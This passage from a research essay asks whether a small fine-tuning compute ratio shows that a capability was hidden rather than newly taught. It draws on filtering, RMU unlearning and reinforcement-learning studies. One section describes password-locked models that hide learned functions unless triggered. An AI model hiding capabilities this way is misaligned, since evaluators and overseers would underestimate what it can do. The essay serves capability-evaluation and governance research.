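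- 1.5 times higher with document filtering than with RMU
- 3 times higher when the model had read medical tokens without learning to predict them
- 13 times higher when placeholders had replaced them.

A factor of 13 might be enough to distinguish missing knowledge from hidden knowledge, but a factor of 1.5 isn't, because a poor learning rate or slightly less relevant papers could easily change the number of tokens by that much. A judge can't tell from the amount of fine-tuning alone which of these models someone started from.

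The experiment also shows that a compute-equivalent gain can be large without latent knowledge. Fine-tuning made up for the 7,000-fold setback in loss, even though the model's pretraining data excluded nearly all medical text.

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) reports a similar experiment and gives the token counts needed to calculate a ratio. Glarou and Jaggi pretrained models of 113 million to 1.03 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter. Their document filter caught 99% of medical documents in a test. They counted how many tokens of medical papers a model pretrained on filtered data had to be trained on before it predicted such papers as well as the model pretrained on unfiltered data.

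For the three smaller sizes, they also tested how well the models answered medical questions at that point. The last two columns of the table show how much worse the filtered model was than the unfiltered one at predicting the correct answers, measured in natural log probability per token. Zero would mean that fine-tuning had closed the gap.

| Parameters | Pretraining tokens | Fine-tuning tokens | Compute ratio | Gap on medical answers before | Gap after |
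|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 2.3 billion | 0.13 million | 0.006% | 1.36 | 1.39 |
| 224 million | 4.5 billion | 0.12 million | 0.003% | 1.26 | 1.32 |
| 521 million | 10.4 billion | 0.12 million | 0.001% | 1.37 | 1.54 |

The filtered models matched the unfiltered ones on medical papers after only about three weight updates, but their answers to medical questions had not improved. A gap of 1.54 means the filtered model gave each token of a correct answer roughly a fifth of the probability that the unfiltered model gave it. Applying the compute criterion to the result on papers would therefore lead to the wrong conclusion that the filtered models had known medicine all along.

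Fine-tuning on research papers also made the models slightly worse at questions on other subjects, by up to 0.24 on the same scale. A decline of that size could have hidden a small gain in medicine but not a large one. The most likely explanation is that three updates were enough to teach the models how medical papers are written. Much of what makes a paper hard to predict is its vocabulary and style, and a model can adjust to those without learning which drug treats which disease. Loss on a kind of text is therefore a poor test of whether fine-tuning has restored knowledge of its subject.

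Glarou and Jaggi also separated hidden from missing knowledge within a single model by applying RMU to models that had already been through filtered pretraining. The filter had kept most medical knowledge out, and RMU suppressed what remained. At 521 million parameters, RMU widened the gap on medical answers to 5.35. Fine-tuning on 0.16 million tokens, or 0.0015% of the pretraining compute, then reduced the gap to 1.63, close to the 1.54 in the model with filtering alone. The fine-tuning therefore undid nearly all of the suppression but did not supply the missing knowledge.

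This result agrees with the compute criterion as long as the test is question answering. The comparison is also cleaner than one between two separate models, because the same fine-tuning run acted on both kinds of deficit. But Glarou and Jaggi pretrained each model only once, and the models were too small to be good at medicine even without a filter.

How much fine-tuning a model needs depends on more than whether it has the knowledge. Glarou and Jaggi's method filters out medical text and also, once every 50 steps of pretraining, trains the model to predict some of that text worse. A model with 1.03 billion parameters pretrained this way needed 2.09 million tokens of fine-tuning to match the unfiltered model's loss on medical papers, while one pretrained with filtering alone needed 0.10 million. Neither model had ordinary training in medicine, yet their compute ratios were 0.01% and 0.0005%,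 which differ by a factor of 20.

A model can also lose knowledge. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a method that steers what a model learns about a subject into a designated set of weights during pretraining, so that the developer can remove them later. After that removal, relearning the subject took about as many fine-tuning steps as learning it did for models pretrained on filtered text. Evidence that a subject appeared in the pretraining data is therefore not enough to show that the base model still knows it.

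No filter removes every trace of a subject as broad as medicine, so artificial tasks allow tighter control. Greenblatt and colleagues trained models with 18 million parameters from scratch to apply sequences of 32 invented functions to short strings of digits. The models learned to apply 16 of the functions only when given a password, and otherwise to act as if those functions did nothing. Models that learned to hide the functions from the start of training needed two to four times as many demonstrations to recover them as models that learned to hide them later. All the models recovered the functions after a small number of demonstrations.

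This experiment didn't include a model that had never learned the 16 functions. Including one would have shown how much more fine-tuning it takes to teach a missing procedure than to recover a hidden one. It would also have tested the criterion on a narrow skill, whereas the filtering experiments test it on large bodies of fact.

### Which combinations have evidence

The table sorts the results by compute ratio and by whether the base model had the capability. The dividing line for the ratio is 1% because people usually cite that figure.

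| Compute ratio | Capability present but hidden | Capability absent |
|---|---|---|
| Small (below 1%) | Good evidence that fine-tuning often succeeds. A few demonstrations restored hidden programming and mathematics (Greenblatt and colleagues), and suppressed knowledge returned quickly (O'Brien and colleagues, Glarou and Jaggi). | Some evidence that fine-tuning fails to restore bodies of fact. Models largely resisted at 0.055% (O'Brien and colleagues), and answers did not improve at 0.001% to 0.006% (Glarou and Jaggi). Loss on medical text did recover. No test of narrow skills. |
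| Large (1% or more) | No test in these studies | No test in these studies |

All the evidence is in the row for small ratios, and most of it is far below 1%. Glarou and Jaggi did the longest fine-tuning runs on missing knowledge, reaching a ratio of about 0.08% with their two largest models. These experiments therefore don't show whether fine-tuning at 0.3% or 0.9% can supply knowledge a model never had. InstructGPT's ratio, between 0.31% and 1.8%, is outside the range they tested.

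Within that range, the results support a limited form of the criterion. If a base model does badly on hundreds of varied questions about a subject, and a fine-tune at 0.001% makes it do well on new ones, the model probably knew much of the subject already. Nothing in these experiments suggests that a model could learn a whole subject with so little compute. This inference would be unsafe if the only improvement were a lower loss or success at one narrow task.

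The ratio of fine-tuning to pretraining compute can be large even for a hidden skill. Someone could restore the skill with one demonstration and then keep training until the run had used 5% of the pretraining compute. The capability would still be a revealed one, because most of that compute would have been unnecessary. Glarou and Jaggi therefore tested their models after every update and counted only the tokens needed to reach a fixed target. The compute a developer reports for a whole run is only an upper limit on what the improvement required.

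Enough training on the right text should eventually teach a filtered model a capability it lacks, since the unfiltered models learned the same subjects in pretraining. Nobody has measured how much training the filtered models would need. Rathi and Radford expect that a developer who had filtered out a subject could train it back in fairly efficiently without starting again, because most of the effect of filtering appears early in pretraining. They infer this from how filtered models develop, and they give no figure for the compute.

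The final stage of pretraining in *Deep Ignorance* was about the right size for such a test, with 10% as many tokens as the earlier training. But every filtered model in the study had its data filtered in both stages. Researchers could measure this directly by filtering a harmless subject, such as medicine, out of the main stage and including it in the final stage. All of this concerns supervised fine-tuning, and controlled studies of reinforcement learning raise separate questions.

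### From small models to frontier models

The largest models in these experiments have about 7 billion parameters, and the studies that compare several sizes stop at 1.8 billion. The most capable models are far larger, and their developers have usually trained them on many times more text.

The finding that hidden knowledge can be restored with little compute probably also holds for current systems. As models grew, Rathi and Radford needed a smaller share of the pretraining compute to reverse RMU, and this share fell faster than the share needed to make up for filtering. The experiments with passwords used models that were already competent at programming and mathematics, and these resemble current systems more than the small medical models do.

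There is less reason to expect missing knowledge to stay missing in larger models at the same ratio. For O'Brien and colleagues, a ratio of 0.055% came to 305 million tokens. For DeepSeek-V3, which was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens, it would come to about 8.2 billion, or 27 times as much text. Large models also tend to learn more from each example and know more about related subjects. Rathi and Radford raise the possibility that a sufficiently capable model could learn a filtered subject from the few examples the filter missed, or from a few more in its prompt.

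Filtering set larger models back further, compared with unfiltered models of the same size, so fine-tuning had more to restore. But this didn't raise the ratio of fine-tuning to pretraining needed to match the unfiltered model's loss on medical text. In the experiments by Glarou and Jaggi, the number of fine-tuning tokens stayed close to 0.1 million while the number of pretraining tokens grew ninefold, so the ratio fell from 0.006% to 0.0005%. A fixed percentage therefore doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of learning, and a threshold that suited a small model could be much too generous for a large one.

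It is also harder to be sure that a frontier model has no knowledge of a subject. The keyword filter that O'Brien and colleagues used caught about 98% of the relevant documents in a test. If 0.1% of a 15-trillion-token collection concerned some subject, a filter that missed 2% of those 15 billion tokens would leave 300 million, about as many as O'Brien and colleagues used for fine-tuning. A developer might then believe that the base model had never learned the subject, and conclude that fine-tuning had created a capability that it had only revealed.

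## How much new skill fits inside a small fraction

The argument for the compute criterion starts from the premise that learning a skill takes a lot of training compute. But 1% of the largest runs can be enough to teach a model a lot, since 1% of 10^26 FLOP is 10^24, about three times the compute that OpenAI used to pretrain GPT-3.

One percent of a large model's training compute was a much smaller amount when OpenAI made InstructGPT. The research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-2 took 1.9 × 10^21 FLOP to train, so 1% of GPT-3's compute would have been enough to train GPT-2 about one and a half times. The largest run in Epoch's data, which end in September 2025, is xAI's Grok 4, at 5.0 × 10^26 FLOP. One percent of that is 5.0 × 10^24 FLOP, more than the 4.0 × 10^24 estimated for the whole of DeepSeek-R1. The fractions used in law allow even more compute relative to a small model. The EU's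 fixed limit for modifying a model with systemic risk is a third of 10^25 FLOP, which is 33 times the 10^23 FLOP at which the Commission treats a model as general-purpose.

Each token takes more compute in a large model than in a small one, so compute alone doesn't show how much text a small fraction covers. Training a model with 500 billion active parameters on 33 trillion tokens takes about 10^26 FLOP. One percent of those tokens is 330 billion, slightly more than the 300 billion used to pretrain GPT-3. Even 0.01% is 3.3 billion tokens, or about 25,000 long books.

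### Skills that specialised systems learned from nothing

Specialised AI systems can learn a skill from untrained weights with little compute. The table gives Epoch AI's compute estimates for six such systems. It uses 10^26 FLOP as a round figure for a frontier run, because Kaplan reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than that.

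| System | Skill | Training compute (FLOP) | Share of GPT-3's compute | Share of 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 (2020) | Predicting protein structures | 3.0 × 10^21 | 1% | 0.003% |
| Whisper (2022) | Transcribing speech | 4.2 × 10^21 | 1.4% | 0.004% |
| GraphCast (2023) | Forecasting the weather | 2.1 × 10^22 | 7% | 0.02% |
| AlphaFold 3 (2024) | Predicting how proteins bind to other molecules | 4.1 × 10^22 | 13% | 0.04% |
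| OpenAI Five (2019) | Playing the video game Dota 2 | 6.7 × 10^22 | 22% | 0.07% |
| AlphaStar (2019) | Playing the video game StarCraft II | 1.1 × 10^23 | 35% | 0.11% |

Together the six took about 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP, or 0.25% of the frontier run. The skills they learned were hard. OpenAI Five beat the world champions at Dota 2, and biologists had worked on predicting protein structures for about fifty years before AlphaFold 2. The premise is therefore false as a general claim about frontier-sized runs, because a network can learn a hard skill from scratch with around 0.1% of the compute, and sometimes with a few thousandths of a percent.

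The figures for game-playing systems are the least certain. Epoch AI's current data list 6.5 × 10^20 FLOP of training compute for AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go. An older Epoch AI post gave a figure above 10^23, at least 150 times as much. The lower figure may leave out the compute used for the games the system played against itself. If AlphaStar's figure were ten times too low for a similar reason, its training would still have taken only about 1% of 10^26 FLOP.

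The table shows what the compute could achieve, but a language model would not necessarily learn the same skills as efficiently. DeepMind built knowledge of protein geometry into the design of AlphaFold 2, and AlphaStar could practise against copies of itself for as long as its developers liked. Specialised networks also tend to be much smaller. With 3 × 10^21 FLOP, a network of 100 million parameters can process 5 trillion tokens, while a language model with 500 billion active parameters can process only about a billion. A language model might therefore need far more compute than AlphaStar to become good at StarCraft, but it might need far less than a specialised network for skills that depend on language, because it has already been trained on language.

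### The same lesson at different ratios

The fraction depends on how much compute pretraining took, as well as on how much fine-tuning is done. Fine-tuning with 10^21 FLOP is 1% of pretraining compute for a model pretrained with 10^23 FLOP, and 0.001% for one pretrained with 10^26. A larger model can be trained on less text with the same compute, so it is fairer to compare models of equal size. For a model with 8 billion parameters, 10^21 FLOP is enough to train on about 20 billion tokens, however long its pretraining was.

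| Model | Pretraining compute (FLOP) | Compute ratio of the same fine-tune |
|---|---|---|
| Megatron-LM, 8.3 billion parameters (Nvidia, 2019) | 9.1 × 10^21 | 11% |
| Nemotron-3-8B (Nvidia, 2023) | 1.8 × 10^23 | 0.6% |
| The 8-billion-parameter model from earlier examples, with 15 trillion tokens | 7.2 × 10^23 | 0.14% |

A common rule of thumb for compute-optimal training is about 20 tokens per parameter, or 160 billion tokens for a model with 8 billion parameters. The third model was trained on more than 90 times that, and such overtraining makes every later fine-tune look tiny as a fraction of pretraining compute. Longer pretraining may also have taught the model more of the skill, but that fraction doesn't show whether it did.

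Better training methods have the opposite effect, because they let a developer reach the same ability with less pretraining. Ho and colleagues estimate that the required compute falls sixfold each year, or ninefold if one follows the models with the best training methods instead of those with the highest capability.

Other estimates vary widely, partly because they measure different things. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a two- to sixfold fall, based on a 2024 study. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, finds only about 1.6-fold a year with the data and model size fixed. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) pools four estimates into the equivalent of 2.5-fold, but its main estimate is for the compute needed to run a model and comes from the prices of a small set of open models. At the high end, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic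 Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* measures how quickly developers reduce the compute needed to reach a capability level that an earlier model had already reached. Its overall figure depends on subjective weights for different capability levels.

Suppose a model takes 10^26 FLOP to pretrain today, and two years from now someone pretrains an equally capable model with better methods. A fine-tune of 10^21 FLOP is 0.001% of today's pretraining compute. The table shows what share of the later model's pretraining compute it would be.

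| Yearly fall in compute | Estimate | Share after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | Gundlach | 0.003% |
| 2.5-fold | *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | 0.006% |
| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues | 0.04% |
| 60-fold | MIRI | 3.6% |

The ratio could stay far below 1% or rise well above it with no change in the fine-tuning compute. If fine-tuning became more efficient at the same rate as pretraining, the ratio for a given lesson would stay the same. The rate of efficiency gains may also depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better methods made large runs about 3,360 times more efficient over roughly a decade, but made runs of 10^16 FLOP perhaps only 20 times more efficient. If so, the ratio's denominator, pretraining compute, has shrunk fastest for the largest models.

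Comparing each year's largest models gives the opposite trend, because developers have also been using more compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts that growth at about fivefold a year for the most compute-intensive models. If the judge always compares a fine-tune of fixed size with the largest new model, the fine-tune's share therefore falls to about a fifth of its previous value each year.

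Neither trend is a reliable guide to a particular model. A fine-tune of 10^24 FLOP would be 0.2% of Grok 4's estimated compute, but more than 1% of what most of the 2026 Claude models took, even though some of those are more capable than Grok 4. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish says that outsiders had generally overestimated Claude's training compute, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). The forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) adds that Anthropic's figure includes reinforcement learning, so pretraining alone took even less. One commenter, Vladimir Nesov, had guessed 3 × 10^26 FLOP for the Claude Opus 4 models and now thinks that several of them took less than 10^26. For those models, dividing fine-tuning compute by his earlier guess would have given a ratio at least three times too low.

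### How many facts would fit?

Facts are the easiest kind of new knowledge to count. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models from scratch on invented biographies, which gave each person's birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and place of work in varied wording. They then calculated how many bits of this information each model had stored, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Models trained on each fact 1,000 times could store about 2 bits per parameter, and those trained on each fact 100 times could store about 1. The models could also use the facts to answer questions, so they had done more than memorise sentences.

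A typical fact in these biographies contains about 9 bits. A birth date has 12 × 28 × 200 possible values, so it contains 16 bits, and a choice among 300 universities contains about 8. The employer determines the place of work, so each person has five independent facts totaling about 47 bits.

At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters could store 16 billion bits, or 1.7 billion such facts. For a short fine-tune, the tighter limit is the number of repetitions it can afford:

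number of facts = fine-tuning tokens / (exposures per fact × tokens per exposure)

If stating a fact takes 20 tokens, 1,000 exposures take 20,000 tokens. The table applies the formula to the 8-billion-parameter model, which was pretrained on 15 trillion tokens.

| Compute ratio | Fine-tuning tokens | Facts at 1,000 exposures | Facts at 100 exposures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 150 million | 7,500 | 75,000 |
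| 0.01% | 1.5 billion | 75,000 | 750,000 |
| 0.1% | 15 billion | 750,000 | 7.5 million |
| 1% | 150 billion | 7.5 million | 75 million |

Suppose that knowing a narrow subject means knowing 10,000 facts. Teaching all of them with 1,000 exposures each would take 200 million tokens, a compute ratio of 0.0013%. For the largest model whose medical answers Glarou and Jaggi tested, a similar ratio was only 120,000 tokens, enough to teach six facts under the same assumptions. Their models' failure to learn medicine at that ratio is therefore weak evidence about what a model pretrained on trillions of tokens could learn.

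The estimate relies on Allen-Zhu and Li's results for models trained from scratch. A pretrained model might need fewer exposures because it has already learned English, or more if new facts interfere with old ones. The last column also assumes that a model with plenty of spare capacity learns nearly every fact after 100 exposures. Pretraining will have used some of the model's capacity, but 7.5 million facts need less than half a percent of the total.

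The figure of 2 bits per parameter is also unsettled. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a later estimate of about 3.6 bits. It also cites a study of Wikidata, a large public database, which estimated that a model would need about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data to memorise every fact in it. A different capacity figure would change the table little, because the limit there is how often the data is repeated.

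Concentrated text may teach facts more efficiently than pretraining does. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed the biographies with seven times as much junk text, models trained with 100 exposures to each fact stored 20 times less of the useful information than they did without the junk. Even with 1,000 exposures, they stored 1.3 times less than models trained with only 100 exposures and no junk. Marking the useful text with a special token reduced the loss at 100 exposures from 20-fold to 2-fold. Pretraining text is a similar mixture, so a model may need far fewer exposures to learn a fact in a focused fine-tune than in pretraining.

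Most documents aren't written to drill facts, however. A set of scientific papers may state many of its facts only once or twice. This may help explain why O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models relearned little from 305 million tokens of papers, even though that is enough text to repeat about 15,000 facts 1,000 times each.

The calculation doesn't extend to procedures such as a method of proof. A procedure might be describable in a few sentences, yet a model might still need a lot of practice to apply it reliably. The specialised systems give examples of how much compute was enough for one network to learn a procedure, but not a general estimate of how much is needed.

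### Are new skills built from old ones?

The best defense of the criterion is that large models learn new things quickly because of what they already know. On this view, even a skill the base model lacked consists largely of skills it had, so it is fair to say most of the capability was already there.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites a 2024 finding that models with 7 billion parameters acquire facts significantly more effectively than models with 1 billion. Davidson and colleagues note that post-training enhancements often work only in sufficiently large models. Pretraining also matters a great deal. Training GPT-2 from scratch took about twice as much compute as a fine-tune of 10^21 FLOP, so anything impressive that such a fine-tune achieves in a frontier model must rely heavily on what the model had already learned.

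A model that can already count, compare cards, follow rules and plan a move ahead needs little fine-tuning to learn a newly invented card game, because the training only has to supply the rules and some practice. Having the components beforehand is also relevant to risk, because a base model that has most of the components of a dangerous skill is closer to acquiring it than one that has none.

But the reply contradicts a premise the argument needs, that adding new skills after pretraining still takes a lot of compute. If existing knowledge lets a model learn new skills with little compute, we should expect a small compute ratio whether fine-tuning reveals a skill or teaches one. The inference should also get weaker as models improve, because a more capable model has more knowledge to build on and needs less training for each new skill.

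The reply also changes the question from whether the base model had the capability to how much of it the model had. Neither the compute ratio nor the amount of information added by fine-tuning measures that. A random ten-digit phone number contains only about 33 bits, but a model that has never seen it has a one in ten billion chance of guessing it. The 10,000 facts in the earlier example contain about 93,000 bits, or 12 kilobytes, which is a tiny fraction of what the model can store. If the base model can't supply these facts within the judge's sampling budget, then fine-tuning created the ability to answer questions about them, even though the model also relies on English and general knowledge from pretraining.

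## Judging reinforcement learning by its compute

Fine-tuning on well-chosen demonstrations can teach a model a lot with little compute, while reinforcement learning can use a lot of compute to teach it very little. In the most common form of reinforcement learning for reasoning, the model writes a long attempt at a problem, a program checks whether the final answer is right, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The model may generate thousands of tokens for each "right" or "wrong" it receives.

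### Bits per FLOP

*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), from the Oxford AI governance group AIGI, compares how much information a model can learn from pretraining and from reinforcement learning. In pretraining, the model sees the correct next token after every prediction. Identifying one token from a vocabulary of tens of thousands takes about 16 bits, so the model can learn at most 16 bits or so from each token. Once it predicts ordinary text fairly well, this falls to about 3 bits. In reinforcement learning on hard problems, the model learns at most one bit from a whole attempt, which can easily exceed 10,000 tokens.

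The model gets the full bit only if it succeeds half the time, because otherwise the result is less of a surprise. With a success rate of p, the expected information is

H(p) = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

The table applies this to 10,000 tokens of training for the 8-billion-parameter model from earlier examples. The compute figures use the earlier counts of 6 FLOP per parameter per token for demonstrations and 8 for attempts. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses the same counts.

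| Training on 10,000 tokens | FLOP | Bits, at most | FLOP per bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration, at 3 bits per token | 4.8 × 10^14 | 30,000 | 1.6 × 10^10 |
| Attempt with a 50% success rate | 6.4 × 10^14 | 1 | 6.4 × 10^14 |
| Attempt with a 5% success rate | 6.4 × 10^14 | 0.29 | 2.2 × 10^15 |
| Attempt with a 0.1% success rate | 6.4 × 10^14 | 0.011 | 5.6 × 10^16 |

Even at the ideal success rate, reinforcement learning needs 40,000 times as much compute per bit as fine-tuning on demonstrations. In the previous section's fine-tune of 10^21 FLOP, the 20 billion tokens of demonstrations could supply about 60 billion bits. The same compute would cover 1.6 million reinforcement learning attempts, which could supply 1.6 million bits. Supplying 60 billion bits through rewards would take about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, more than 50 times the model's pretraining compute.

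These figures are upper limits, and a model may learn much less. Most of the bits in a demonstration also concern wording that doesn't affect whether the answer is right. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) argues that rewards supply few bits but separate them cleanly from the noise, while supervised fine-tuning makes a model absorb much that is irrelevant to the task. AIGI adds that partial credit could supply more than one bit per attempt. Even 1.6 million bits is substantial, since the 10,000 facts in the previous section's example contain only about 93,000.

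But rewards can't teach a model facts the way demonstrations can, because a reward only confirms what the model has already guessed. One demonstration can contain the random phone number from the previous section, while a model learning only from rewards would need about ten billion guesses to get it right once.

Researchers disagree about how poor the returns are in practice. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord uses OpenAI's benchmark data to estimate that it typically takes 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute to match the gain from using 100 times more compute per answer. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) calls the data on these returns thin.

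### How a rare answer becomes the usual one

Many developers add a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. Li and Liu use this penalty to explain why reinforcement learning often brings out behaviour that a model already had. Let p0(y|x) be the probability that the base model gives response y to prompt x, q(y|x) the probability after training, and R(x,y) the reward. Training then tries to maximise

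average reward − β × KL(q ‖ p0)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones, and β sets how heavily that movement counts against the reward. The best possible result is

q*(y|x) ∝ p0(y|x) × exp(R(x,y) / β)

Training multiplies the original probability of each response by a factor that depends only on its reward, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

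Suppose the base model answers a problem correctly 0.1% of the time and gives one particular wrong answer 50% of the time. A correct answer earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0.

| β | Multiplier for a correct answer | Correct answer | Common wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | none | 0.1% | 50% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.27% | 49.9% |
| 0.2 | 148 | 12.9% | 43.6% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 95.7% | 2.2% |

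The wrong answer starts out 500 times as likely, so the correct one overtakes it when exp(1/β) exceeds 500, at β below about 0.16. In general, response a overtakes response b when its reward advantage, divided by β, exceeds ln(p0(b) / p0(a)). Because the reward is in an exponent, halving β from 0.2 to 0.1 raises the success rate from 13% to 96%. On a benchmark, this would look like a sudden new ability, although the base model had a 63% chance of finding the answer within a thousand attempts.

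Li and Liu show that supervised fine-tuning has the same form, with the demonstrations acting as the reward. The implied reward for a response is β × ln(p_demo / p0), where p_demo is its probability in the demonstrations and p0 is its probability under the base model. We therefore can't tell from the type of training alone whether it created a capability. If the demonstrations contain something the base model would practically never write, p0 approaches zero and the implied reward grows without limit. Li and Liu treat this as the point where training can no longer be described as reweighting the base model's responses.

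Taken literally, though, the formula never reaches that boundary in a language model. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that such a model gives every permitted response some probability above zero, and that any rewarded response can become dominant if β is small enough. NVIDIA used β = 0.0001 in a long training run discussed below. With a reward of 1, the multiplier is then about 10^4,343, enough to raise an answer's probability from 10^−4,000 to nearly 1.

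No real run does this, because the model learns only from the attempts it makes. If each attempt has a one-in-a-billion chance of producing an answer, a run of 1.6 million attempts has a 0.16% chance of producing it at least once. In practice, the number of attempts and how the model generates them are usually what limit reinforcement learning.

### Where reweighting stops explaining the gain

For this reason, Li and Liu define four regimes by what a model can reach under a finite budget.

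| Regime | What the base model can do | What training can do |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration-covered elicitation | Produces the behaviour regularly | Make it stable, as with a format or a style |
| Tail reweighting | Succeeds rarely, but within a feasible number of attempts | Make the rare successes common |
| Barrier-crossing discovery | Practically never gets through a series of unlikely intermediate steps | Succeed if search, feedback on steps, tools or interaction change how attempts arise |
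| Unsupported | Produces nothing that training could reinforce | Nothing, without new information or a different learning process |

Reweighting no longer adequately explains learning at the barrier. Suppose a proof takes ten steps and the model has a 1% chance of getting each one right. The chance of a complete proof is then 10^−20, so a model rewarded only for finished proofs will almost never receive a reward. If a checker can confirm each step before the model continues, the model needs about 100 attempts per step, or 1,000 in total. That takes very little compute, and training on the finished proof could teach the model something it would almost never have produced by ordinary sampling.

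*What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) tested a path-finding task that the base model never solved. Four training methods received no rewards and learned nothing. Two of them also estimated the value of intermediate states from further attempts by the same model. Those attempts failed too, so both methods still learned nothing with about five times as much training. All four methods solved an easier version of the task, on which the base model started with a success rate of about 20%. Training on the harder version could have continued until the compute ratio passed 100% without creating any capability.

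Game-playing systems such as AlphaStar mostly avoid this problem by playing against copies of themselves. Evenly matched opponents each win about half the games, so the reward is informative from the start, and a network can learn a skill it entirely lacked.

### When the base model gets more attempts

The main evidence that reinforcement learning only reweights comes from Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual problems, and plotted pass@k against the number of attempts. Most of the mathematics models had 7 to 32 billion parameters and had gone straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning.

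The models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems than their base models when given one attempt at each, but the base models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at 128 attempts. During one training run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts (pass@256) fell.

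Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on the hardest school mathematics problems it had solved, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25. The pattern also held in programming, where guessing rarely works because a program has to pass a set of tests. They argue that the trained models' solutions were already likely under the base model, but they checked this on only two problems.

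By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, beat its base model at every number of attempts. This supports Li and Liu's view that the source of the training data matters more than the training method. Yue and colleagues leave open whether much longer reinforcement learning could also enable a model to solve problems its base model can't.

NVIDIA tried longer training in a project called ProRL. *Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) describes training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction-following. The team periodically replaced the reference model in the penalty with a recent version of the model in training. The reweighting then starts again from that version, so the penalty no longer ties the model to its original behaviour.

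The run took about 16,000 H100-hours. That is 2.8 × 10^22 FLOP at 50% utilisation, or 1.1 × 10^22 at 20%, which may be more realistic because generating text uses chips inefficiently. The compute ratio is between about 7% and 17%, using the same stand-in for pretraining compute as in the JustRL example, 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP.

The average score rose by 14.7% on mathematics and 54.8% on logic puzzles. Some of the improvement on puzzles was superficial, because the original model often put its answers in the wrong format.

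Wu and colleagues then gave two ProRL models and their starting model thousands of attempts at each question, up to 8,192 in mathematics and 16,384 on some puzzles. For the second ProRL model, the results on 3,404 questions were

- 2,388 that both models solved at least once
- 48 that only the trained model solved
- 175 that only the starting model solved
- 793 that neither solved.

On one difficult graph-colouring task, ProRL raised the single-attempt success rate from 12% to 96%, but with 2,048 attempts the base and trained models both solved every problem. Under the sampling test with that budget, the capability counts as revealed, even though the run's compute ratio was far above 1%.

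On three other puzzle types, the first ProRL model stayed ahead at the largest number of attempts tested. Its skills on these puzzles are better candidates for capabilities that reinforcement learning created. The 175 losses don't count against them, because a model can gain one ability while losing another.

Chance also affects the counts. A question that a model solves on average once in 4,000 attempts has a 36% chance of going unsolved in 4,096 attempts, so two batches of answers from the same model would show some gains and losses. But chance alone should produce about as many gains as losses, so the net loss is probably real. The same imbalance appeared in models of up to 14 billion parameters, where newly solved questions made up at most 2% of the successes.

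Wu and colleagues also trained one base model in two ways on the same mathematics dataset and compared the results at 256 attempts. Reinforcement learning produced a net loss on four of six benchmarks, and supervised fine-tuning on none. Compared with training on demonstrations, reinforcement learning seems to trade some breadth for reliability.

### Can reinforcement learning combine old skills into new ones?

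Mathematics benchmarks are a poor test for new skills because a modern base model has already seen a great deal of mathematics. Researchers have therefore designed tasks whose components they can teach separately. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, describes an influential experiment in which Yuan and colleagues taught models individual functions f and g but withheld the combination f(g(x)). Reinforcement learning taught the models to combine the functions, and the skill carried over to new settings. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) used the same 24 string functions and also found that reinforcement learning after supervised training substantially improved performance on combinations of several lengths.

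In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) got a different result. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on arithmetic in an unfamiliar notation. When the supervised examples included problems with two linked parts, reinforcement learning extended the skill to problems with three to five. It produced no improvement when the examples covered only the separate parts, even though the model had every component skill.

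Krishnamurthy and colleagues' other experiments show how much reinforcement learning can achieve by selecting among methods a model already knows. Some problems were easier to solve by working forwards and others by working backwards. A model that had seen both methods in supervised training chose between them at random and scored 47% on longer problems. Reinforcement learning taught it to match the method to the problem and also made it better at working backwards, which raised the score to 96%. A model that had seen only the forward method went from 57% to 58%, and the researchers never saw a new method emerge.

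Qu offers a way to reconcile the results on combining skills. The experiment used two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit. Qu gave small models different supervised training and then gave them all the same 150 updates of reinforcement learning, which rewarded only fully correct sequences of two to four operations.

| Model and supervised training | Success in one attempt, before and after | Success within 64 attempts, before and after |
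|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, both operations separately | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
| Gemma-3-1B, both operations separately | 0%, 47.6% | 0%, 50.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, both operations and 100 combined examples | 6.4%, 45.2% | 18.0%, 48.2% |
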